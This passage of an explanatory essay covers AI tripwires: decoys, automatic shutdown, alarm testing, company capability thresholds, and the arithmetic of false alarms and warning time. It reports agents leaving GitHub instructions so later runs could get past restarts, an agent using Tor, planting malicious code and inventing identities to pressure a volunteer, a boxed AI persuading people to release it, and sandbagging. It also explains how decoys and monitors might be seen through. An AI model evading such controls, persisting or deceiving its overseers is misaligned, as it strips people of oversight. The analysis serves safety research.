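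This works only if the restart erases everything the AI has learned, including anything it has left elsewhere. The 2026 *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how agents got around this limit during a hacking test with open internet access. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these instructions.

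### Decoys

A decoy is a resource that no honest task requires, such as a fake password in a file that nobody needs to open. Security engineers also call decoys honeypots, or canaries when they are passwords or keys. Most alarms have to separate suspicious activity from a large amount of ordinary activity, but honest users almost never touch a good decoy, so a single touch is strong evidence of an intruder. If half of all intruders touch a decoy and only one in 10,000 honest users does, an intruder is 5,000 times more likely to touch it than an honest user is. The chance that a given touch is hostile also depends on how common intruders are.

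*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) applies the idea to AI agents that might cheat to earn a higher reward. Developers would deliberately leave plausible security holes that an agent with the right goals would not exploit, and stop any agent that used one. The paper warns that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" the trap and avoid it while still doing less obvious harm. Armstrong and his colleagues compare decoys to the apple in the Garden of Eden, which would have been a poor test if Adam and Eve had been smarter than God. They consider decoys important while an oracle is being developed but almost useless once it is superintelligent.

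Decoys work against skilled people. USENIX, a computing association, published a review of experiments in which decoys slowed and confused professional security testers and set off alerts that revealed the testers' presence. The review attributes the effect to human limitations, which AI agents may not share.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys against small language models attacking a mock records service. The service had a real flaw, a debugging page that leaked a working key. In the first experiment, the decoys were a fake backup file and an outdated internal interface, both placed away from the leak. The model took the real key and exported the records in six requests without touching either decoy.

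Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with another model under three conditions. With the leak open, the model stole the records in all 20 sessions. With the leak closed, it failed in all 20. With a decoy key in place of the real one, it also failed in all 20, but in 19 of them it used the decoy key and the service blocked it. Closing the leak was enough to prevent every theft, so the decoy's only measurable benefit was identifying the intruder. The experiments used small models and one artificial target, so the results can't show how a leading model would behave. They do suggest placing a decoy where an intruder needs to look, since an agent that already has what it needs has no reason to explore.

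Another of Ghifiardi's trials cast doubt on the assumption that honest users leave decoys alone. A legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debugging page, chose the "leaked" key instead, and was blocked. Ghifiardi concludes that an AI agent touching a decoy is strong evidence but not proof, and recommends narrow, reversible responses, such as blocking only that agent for 15 minutes.

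It is unclear how well current agents avoid decoys they recognise. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise honeypots and avoid them, while *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) cites a finding that agents keep acting on traps even after saying they have recognised them. The second finding is encouraging for now, but the behaviour looks like a flaw that developers could easily train away.

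Operators must also decide whether to reveal that they use decoys. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, a report on trials by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says that 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their decoys. It also says there is evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company has some. Developers could tell an AI that decoys exist without revealing where they are. This might deter it from misbehaving, but developers would then learn less about what it would do if it didn't expect to be caught.

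### Automatic shutdown or a human decision

Software can respond to an alarm far faster than a person can. In another test, on a cloud server, Ghifiardi connected a decoy to a system that automatically blocked whoever touched it. When the attacker began logging in to the decoy, the system refused its next request within about 0.3 seconds, even though the attacker held a valid key. A legitimate user of the same service completed all 100 of its requests.

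On the morning of 28 July 2026, security monitoring at AISI flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped every run within an hour, which is quick by human standards, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. In that time, an agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and had invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, which the volunteer refused to do. The monitoring was a general system that picked up the traffic after the fact, and AISI is now adding monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen.

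The alert was also partly luck, because the agent set it off by using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had deceived people over an ordinary connection, that alarm might not have gone off.

False stops are expensive, which is the case for leaving the decision to a person, but waiting for that person can be more expensive. Suppose a false stop wastes £10,000 of computing time, and waiting an hour for a decision would allow £1 million of damage if the alarm is real. An automatic stop is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above about 1%. The break-even chance is far lower for a catastrophe, so most alarms from a sensible tripwire would be false.

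Developers may not tolerate this, and Babcock and colleagues, like Bostrom, warn that developers could disable such an alarm, "to disastrous effect". A real alarm can easily be mistaken for a false one. This might have happened at Alibaba if the team had accepted its first guess, that the cause was a configuration mistake.

If a person can cancel an alarm, the AI can try to persuade them to do it. In informal experiments, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in conversation with volunteers who would receive $10 if they kept him in. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts. The containment guidelines suggest that an alarm might have to censor its own report, presumably because the details could include messages designed to manipulate readers. This would leave investigators with less information.

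The two approaches can work together if software immediately takes a step that people can undo, such as freezing the agent with its memory intact, and a person decides what to do next. What happens if that person hesitates also matters. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes rules under which staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company is also working on automatic termination for when nobody responds.

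### Keeping the alarm in working order

A broken alarm is as silent as a working one that has detected nothing. One remedy is to have the alarm regularly signal that it is working, and to let the AI run only while the signal keeps arriving, so that cutting the alarm's connection stops the AI. Because a capable system might forge the signal, the alarm should include the time in each message and sign it with a secret key. Ghifiardi's system protected its alerts this way and rejected any that were forged, repeated or more than 30 seconds old.

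Engineers also need to test the alarm by deliberately triggering it. Staging a forbidden network connection, for example, tests the whole chain from detection to shutdown. Sending a practice message to the engineer on duty tests only the last part, just as the test button on many household smoke detectors checks the battery and horn but not whether smoke can get into the chamber.

How often engineers test an alarm determines how long a fault can go unnoticed. If an alarm fails at a random moment and engineers test it every 30 days, it will be out of action for 15 days on average before they find out. Daily tests reduce this to half a day. In its trials, the NCSC found that decoys need constant tuning and regular updates, and ITPro's *The NCSC touts honeypots and ‘cyber deception’ tactics* reports a warning that decoys could create "a false sense of security".

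Babcock and colleagues recommend varied drills for the people or systems that supervise an AI, since a predictable drill tests only whether they remember the last one. The AI should not be able to observe the drills, because it could learn from them where the alarms are. The alarm software also needs checking. Ghifiardi found two faults in the program that collected alerts, one of which could have let an intruder reach other machines on the internal network.

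### What the surroundings cannot detect

These designs weaken some premises of the bypass argument much more than others. Secrecy and hidden decoys make it less likely that the system knows what will set off the alarm. Layers of isolation make the alarm harder to tamper with, because the system needs several different skills and gets little chance to practise them. Automatic shutdown removes the person the system might have persuaded.

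Simple physical barriers also reduce the advantage a system gains from being more capable than its designers. Armstrong and his colleagues remark that an oracle might conceivably hack an advanced security lock using a blinking light, but couldn't kick down a wall because it has no limbs.

Technical tripwires don't change a system's goals. They can run continuously, so they avoid the gaps between periodic tests, but they have nothing to react to while a system waits for a better opportunity to act.

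The system can also do harm through its permitted output. An oracle is useful only if its answers leave the box. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an answer could contain a brilliant technology with an undetectable "poison pill", without breaking any rule about networks or files. It also warns that an oracle could become so important to the economy that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did.

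## Capability tests and the thresholds that trigger action

A tripwire in a system's surroundings can't detect anything until the system acts. A capability threshold can give an earlier warning, because testers can measure what a model could do before it does it. However, nobody can run the conclusive test. For example, no laboratory will ask volunteers to use a model to make a biological weapon, so testers measure performance on a safer task and argue that it is close enough to the dangerous one.

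### From a harm to a promise

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, worked through an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. It starts with a catastrophic attack using a chemical or biological weapon. Few people know how to make one, and an AI that could stand in for an expert adviser would greatly increase their number. Evaluators would therefore test for something more specific than knowledge of biology, namely whether the model could coach a malicious non-expert, answering questions as they come up, until that person had a substantial chance of succeeding.

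The ideal test would be an uplift study in which determined people with no relevant training tried to produce a weapon, half with the model's help and half with only search engines and textbooks. Since nobody can run that study, Karnofsky lists substitutes, each cheaper and less realistic than the last. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials. A human expert can play the AI and advise volunteers by text chat, which shows researchers where expert help matters most and gives them realistic questions to put to a model later. Testers can also skip the volunteers and ask the model about chemistry and biology, as most did in 2024.

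A question test is most informative when the model does badly, because answering questions is easier than coaching a novice through the whole job. A model that can't answer the questions almost certainly can't coach, but one that answers them well may or may not be able to. The developer can therefore stop worrying about a model that scores below the pass mark, but has reason to run a harder test on one that scores above it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works roughly like this. When a model exceeds an "indicative threshold" on an automated test, the company's advisers can declare that the model has the dangerous ability or order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study.

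The last step is to specify the safeguards. Karnofsky's example needs two, because people could get at a dangerous ability in two ways. A user might "jailbreak" the model by finding a prompt that gets around its training to refuse. A thief might copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, and retrain it to stop refusing. So if a model has the ability, the developer may release it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer who can't meet both conditions must not release the model or even keep it. Someone who thinks the ability is decades away loses little by making this commitment, beyond the cost of the tests.

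### Six proposed tripwires

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes six abilities that might deserve a commitment of this kind. Each had to be plausible fairly soon, specific enough to test, and very damaging, with some real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. Each also had to require protections that take a lot of preparation, since developers should apply easy ones now.

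| Proposed tripwire ability | What testers would compare it with |
|---|---|
| Advising a non-expert on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | A human expert adviser |
| Helping a moderately resourced state to develop advanced chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team of top experts in 2023 |
| Improving a moderately resourced state's hacking operations | The strongest intelligence services |
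| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws much faster | The rate that expert researchers achieve without the model |
| Making professional persuasion much cheaper | The usual cost of changing a vote or prompting some other action |
| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | The research teams of a top AI company, or the pace of progress in 2022–2024 |

Karnofsky presents these as educated guesses and is less sure of the two hacking entries than of some others. Cyberattacks can do great damage (about $10 billion, by one estimate, for the 2017 NotPetya attack), but defenders could use the same AI to find and repair flaws.

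An AI that could change votes cheaply might also be getting better at persuading a company's employees to help it get around the company's safeguards. Karnofsky suggests that the commercial measure in the persuasion entry, which researchers can test on volunteers, might also give early warning of this more alarming ability.

Each tripwire also needs what Karnofsky calls a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that people could run within a year or so. For the first entry, a model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. If a model passes, Karnofsky argues that developers should act on the strong possibility that it has the ability, because testers would have no harder test to run. The model could still turn out to be less useful to a real attacker than it looked.

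### Three company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published detailed frameworks of this kind by 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 version of its framework in September 2026, although it had promised a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The description of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework below follows the Carnegie primer and covers the original version, which the company has since revised.

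| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biology and chemistry; hacking; AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical level | "Critical Capability Levels", including help for amateurs with known biological threats |
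| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The company, which chooses protections case by case |
| What must follow | Continued protections and a published assessment of the risk; delay only in certain circumstances | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development, and a halt until the company has specified them | A hold on release or development, or extra protocols, if protections are not ready |

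Anthropic has changed its promise the most. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the company first committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

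The February 2026 version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its stated reason was that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. One is that it has a clear lead. The other is that it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can show its own risks are contained, in which case Anthropic will at least match them. Both promises apply only to models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or are about to, so neither is attached to the biology thresholds. (The policy adds that Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.)

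The worry about rivals is reasonable, but the change weakens the alarm. Even when a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, the response will depend on what other companies are doing in private. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

Anthropic has also tightened some of its rules. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and shows the full text to at least 200 employees. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that it adds little to the risk rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. These rules don't require the company to stop, but they make it harder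 to hide a misreading.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework weakened the release rules less than it first appeared to. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable protections, having previously ruled out anything above "medium". But the old score was "post-mitigation", meaning it already accounted for safeguards, so a model with a dangerous ability could have qualified for release if its safeguards were good enough. The new framework is clearer because it rates the ability and the safeguards separately.

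The same revision loosened OpenAI's commitments in two ways. One lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, publicly announce that it is lowering its safeguards, judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

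OpenAI dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks because persuasion did not fit its framework's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That decision is defensible if the concern is election advertising, but less so if a system might use persuasion to bypass an alarm. OpenAI does study whether models deceive their overseers or sabotage safeguards, but it treats this as a research topic and sets no High or Critical level for it.

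### Biology on paper and at the bench

The gap between a proxy test and the harm it stands for is easiest to see in biology. Models help a great deal with written tasks, and non-experts who have one write much better protocols than non-experts who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices carried out tasks in a real laboratory. This is close to the second-best test on Karnofsky's list. The two groups began with similarly little laboratory experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 on a 30-point scale. Access to mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

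One explanation is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing that something looks wrong, so a novice may fail even with a perfect protocol. If so, a model will cross a threshold based on written tests before it is dangerous, and the developer will add safeguards too early, which is less harmful than adding them too late.

But a result that is not significant doesn't rule out a useful amount of help. Suppose the trial had two equal groups, and one novice in ten would finish the tasks without a model. If a model doubled this to one in five, the result would probably not be significant. The model would have to raise the success rate to more than one in four for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result. A developer worried about rare catastrophes would care about much smaller effects.

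The result was also soon out of date, because it was published in February 2026 but covered models from mid-2025, which developers had already improved on. A question test takes hours, so developers can run it on every new model, while a trial with human volunteers takes months and may describe a model people no longer use. Developers therefore have to base most decisions on question tests, though these are weaker evidence. Trials are best used to check how far to trust question tests, and they will need repeating, because a better model might close some of the gap between test scores and volunteers' results, for example by looking at photographs of an experiment and explaining what has gone wrong.

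### A hacking threshold that a model crossed

Hacking tests have no such gap between theory and practice, because a model that breaks into a simulated computer network is doing more or less what it would do to break into a real company's network.

OpenAI's framework rates a model's hacking ability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra.

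OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how evidence of Astra's hacking ability built up until the company was sure of it by 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but the flaws were public and the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI therefore made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it built a complete attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the underlying computer.

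OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. In *Safety overview* (2026), the company called Astra its first model to reach the Critical level and said it had significantly strengthened the safeguards.

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published independent confirmation in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The paper reports a test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that AISI has built. Zero Energy has stronger security than AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, which was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy's designers did not deliberately leave a way in, so a model has to find one that they didn't know about.

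GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so on 11, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) says that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

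AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. That is the right way to measure an ability, but the result doesn't show what a member of the public can do with the released version. Nobody was defending the network, whereas a real security team would have had at least five hours to notice the intruder. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which makes it harder to say how they would have done if they had started outside the network. These points limit what the test implies about attacks on real companies, but they cast much less doubt on the conclusion that the models can find their own way through a well-protected network. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating.

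### Why the reading jumped

On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from complete failure to complete success in one step, which looks like the kind of jump that would take a system past an alarm between two tests. The same models improved more gradually on other tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, reports that between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

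Part of the difference may come from how testers score long tasks. A model has to get many steps right in a row to break into a network, so steady improvement on the steps looks like a sudden leap in the final score. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps. Under the simplifying assumption that failing any step ends the attempt, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish about 3% of its attempts (0.9³²). At 95% per step it would finish 19%, and at 99% it would finish 72%.

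Testers can detect progress toward a dangerous capability earlier by counting the steps a model completes in a test. When the AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones in April 2026, the model finished 3 of its 10 attempts but averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The final scores alone would have given testers much less information about how close the weaker models were to finishing.

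### Showing that an ability is absent

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability. When Astra produced a working attack on a hardened browser, the attack itself was sufficient evidence, without a theory of the model's mind or a representative sample of its behaviour. Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder, because testers have to argue that it would fail under every prompt, with every tool and after any further training that a determined person might give it.

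Testers can easily miss an ability that a model has. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of succeeding at a certain attack on each independent attempt. If testers give it 12 attempts, they have a 78% chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. At $168 an attempt, this would cost $16,800.

Testers may also fail to get the model's best performance. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. Under OpenAI's framework, any single round of testing counts as a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers are also told to assume a higher score if they suspect the model of sandbagging, which would make a failed test even less informative.

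Low scores are still good evidence that a model is safe when it is far below the threshold. A better prompt will not turn a model that can't explain what a virus is into an expert adviser. As models improve and pass the easy tests, the developer loses its simplest way of showing that a model is safe, but may still have no proof that it is dangerous. Most of the difficult decisions of 2025 and 2026 were about models in this position.

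### Deciding when a test cannot settle it

A developer in this position has to decide whether the burden of proof is on showing that a model is safe or on showing that it is dangerous. Anthropic chose the former in October 2024, when it replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, because fixed tests could miss new risks or overstate old ones. Outsiders can less easily check a decision made this way, because it takes an expert to judge whether an argument is convincing, whereas anyone can see whether a score is above 80%.

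Anthropic was among the companies that added safeguards in 2025 because they were unsure whether a model had dangerous capabilities. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers to block dangerous exchanges and extra security for the model's weights. Anthropic had ruled out that earlier models would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4.

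This policy is sensible when the protections are bearable. The model will refuse some innocent questions from biologists, and the company will spend more on security, but it can still sell the model. The policy would be much harder to follow at a threshold that required halting all development, where doubt alone could cost billions of dollars.

By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached this lower biology threshold, according to the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests). The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a specialist whose expertise only a few hundred people in the world have. In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz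 agreed, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden leap in advance. A practical reason to share this doubt is that testers can recruit plenty of novices for a trial but few world-leading weapons specialists.

Anthropic has also changed its definition of the higher threshold. In March 2025 the threshold was the ability to substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. In May 2026 the company revised the definition to "better track the threat model of concern". The new wording may well be better, but a threshold is a weaker commitment if the company that set it can rewrite it as models approach it.

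The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to judge. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but warned that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and needed more subjective judgement than the company would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make the case, among other things, that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold, and it published one for Opus 4.6. Such a report can assess how much harm a model might do without first settling whether the model has crossed the threshold. But this approach loses the main advantage of a threshold, which is that people can agree beforehand on what will trigger action.

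The current definition shows why agreement is difficult. Anthropic will consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress and further acceleration looks likely. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if models normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, they would have to improve by the equivalent of about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). OpenAI's nearest equivalent, its Critical level for self-improvement, requires progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months, or an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. AI progress could therefore trigger one company's threshold well before the other's.

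In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if progress held steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown in everything else. It reasoned that the threshold should catch the start of a runaway acceleration, whereas a steady trend might just continue. This reading is coherent, but it means AI could be responsible for most of a company's progress without meeting the threshold.

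An AI that can automate research might be doing much of the analysis behind the risk assessment, and it might also be good at deception. Under Anthropic's policy, developers should therefore allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

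## Missed detections, false alarms and warning time

An alarm can miss a dangerous system or go off for a safe one, and even a correct alarm is little use if it comes too late. A more sensitive alarm gives more warning but also more false alarms, so developers have to balance these problems. Simple arithmetic shows how large each problem is likely to be.

### How many alarms are true

Three numbers describe how well a detector will do. The hit rate, h, is the share of dangerous models that set it off. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe models that set it off. The base rate, p, is the share of all tested models that are dangerous. The share of alarms that are true is then:

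ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Suppose 2% of tested models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, 20 are dangerous, and the test catches 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 safe models. Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or about 14%, are true.

The test is still informative. An alarm raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to 14%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.5%. If a response would prevent the harm, it is worth making whenever the harm would be more than about seven times as bad as the response. But six out of seven alarms will be false. There is a 47% chance that the first five will all be false, and by then even sensible people might conclude that the test is broken.

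Developers facing a tight deadline may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then design new tests to justify the dismissal. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) lists this among the ways that testing can fail.

A second test can increase the share of alarms that are true. Suppose developers retest the 114 flagged models with a different test that has the same error rates but whose errors are independent of the first test's. It will flag about 13 of the 16 dangerous models and 10 of the 98 safe ones, so 57% of the models flagged twice will be dangerous. However, the second test will miss about three dangerous models that the first one caught.

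Nobody knows the real base rate, but it should rise as models improve. At a base rate of 20%, two thirds of the alarms from the same single test would be correct, but by then people may have spent years learning to ignore them.

Some tests trigger an alarm for almost every new model. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its models did well on most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. If dangerous and safe models trigger an alarm equally often (h = f), the alarm doesn't change the probability that a model is dangerous. Anthropic said that, because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

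### How much warning an alarm gives

Suppose a model's ability doubles every d months, and the danger level is b times the level at which the alarm sounds, where b is the safety buffer. Ability has to double log₂(b) times to get from the alarm level to the danger level, which takes d × log₂(b) months.

People can't use the whole gap. If they test every i months, a model might cross the alarm level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next. If they then need r months to respond, the time left over in the worst case is:

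W = d × log₂(b) − i − r

For example, if ability doubles every 4 months and the buffer is fourfold, or two doublings, the gap is 8 months. A 3-month test interval and a 2-month response leave 3 months to spare. If ability doubles every 2 months, the gap is 4 months, and the same tests and response finish a month too late.

The table extends this illustration to other speeds, with the same test interval and response time.

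| Ability doubles every | Gap with a fourfold buffer | Time left over | Smallest buffer that avoids being late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 months | 7 months | 1.8-fold |
| 4 months | 8 months | 3 months | 2.4-fold |
| 2 months | 4 months | −1 month | 5.7-fold |
| 1 month | 2 months | −3 months | 32-fold |

The necessary buffer grows very quickly as progress speeds up, and a larger buffer makes the alarm go off for weaker models. An early warning looks just like a false alarm when it goes off, because in both cases the model isn't dangerous at that point.

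METR has estimated d for one kind of ability. A model's "time horizon" is the length of software task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period it studied, and every 131 days since 2023. Before METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate for the period since 2023 was 165 days. With a fourfold buffer, that revision shortens the gap by 69 days.

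Errors in measuring ability can be more damaging than errors in measuring its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a 2026 reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method tried. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a test understated a model's ability by that much, a fourfold buffer would really be 1.7-fold. With a 4-month doubling time, the buffer would shrink from 8 months to about 3, and the alarm would be nearly two months late.

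The same multiple of task length can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A buffer that covered the easier range would run out sooner than the formula predicts.

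These quantities are hard to pin down, as the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, found in early 2026. In January the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Those two estimates imply a doubling time of about 2 months. But Opus 4.6 could do nearly all of METR's tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 4 months, horizons would take more than 14 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

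METR has since added much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still concludes that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. The doubling time also depends on which ability is measured. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff judged none of the designs useful. If a danger depends on judgement, a doubling time for coding may make it seem closer than it is.

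A buffer can also disappear without any new training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from hacking. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. Other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts.

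Barnett and Thiergart, both at MIRI, add that the warning sign and the dangerous ability may appear together. If they do, b in the formula is 1 and the gap is zero, however often anyone tests. They also point out that a model acting on its own could do harm during training or while only the developer is using it, so a test at the end of training might be too late.

AI may also speed up its own development while an alarm is in use. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If a developer set its buffer assuming a 4-month doubling time and the pace then doubled, the 3 spare months in the illustration would become a 1-month shortfall.

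Slower AI progress gives more warning time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei argues for new laws, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Such a delay adds warning time only once, and only for Anthropic's models, while a longer doubling time across the industry would add it before every threshold.

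### Anthropic's test intervals and safety buffer

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, set both the test interval and the buffer. The company promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training methods had not improved. It aimed to have its alarms sound at one sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger.

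The buffer was larger than the test interval, so even a model just below the alarm level at one test would be a factor of 1.5 short of danger at the next, and training could continue during the tests. Anthropic also promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. During a pause, a slow response uses up no warning time because the model isn't improving, though rivals' models still are.

The policy also had a procedure for false alarms. If an analysis showed that a test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a new one and carry on, once the board had approved the change to the policy. A procedure like this is necessary because a cautious alarm will often go off early. But the motivated reasoning that worries Bova and colleagues could also most easily affect decisions at this step.

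Thomas Broadley, then at the testing group ARC Evals (now METR), objected in a talk that the policy didn't prove the buffer was large enough and didn't require tests often enough. Anthropic's review of the policy's first year partly supports the first objection. Anthropic found that its tests in one domain had not been explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques. Its latest tests had also finished three days late.

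| Version | When Anthropic must assess a model | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | Sixfold |
| October 2024 | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or 6 months of accumulated improvements to a model after training | No fixed size; informal estimates of future progress |
| July 2026 | In a Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, with extra analyses for some models | No fixed size |

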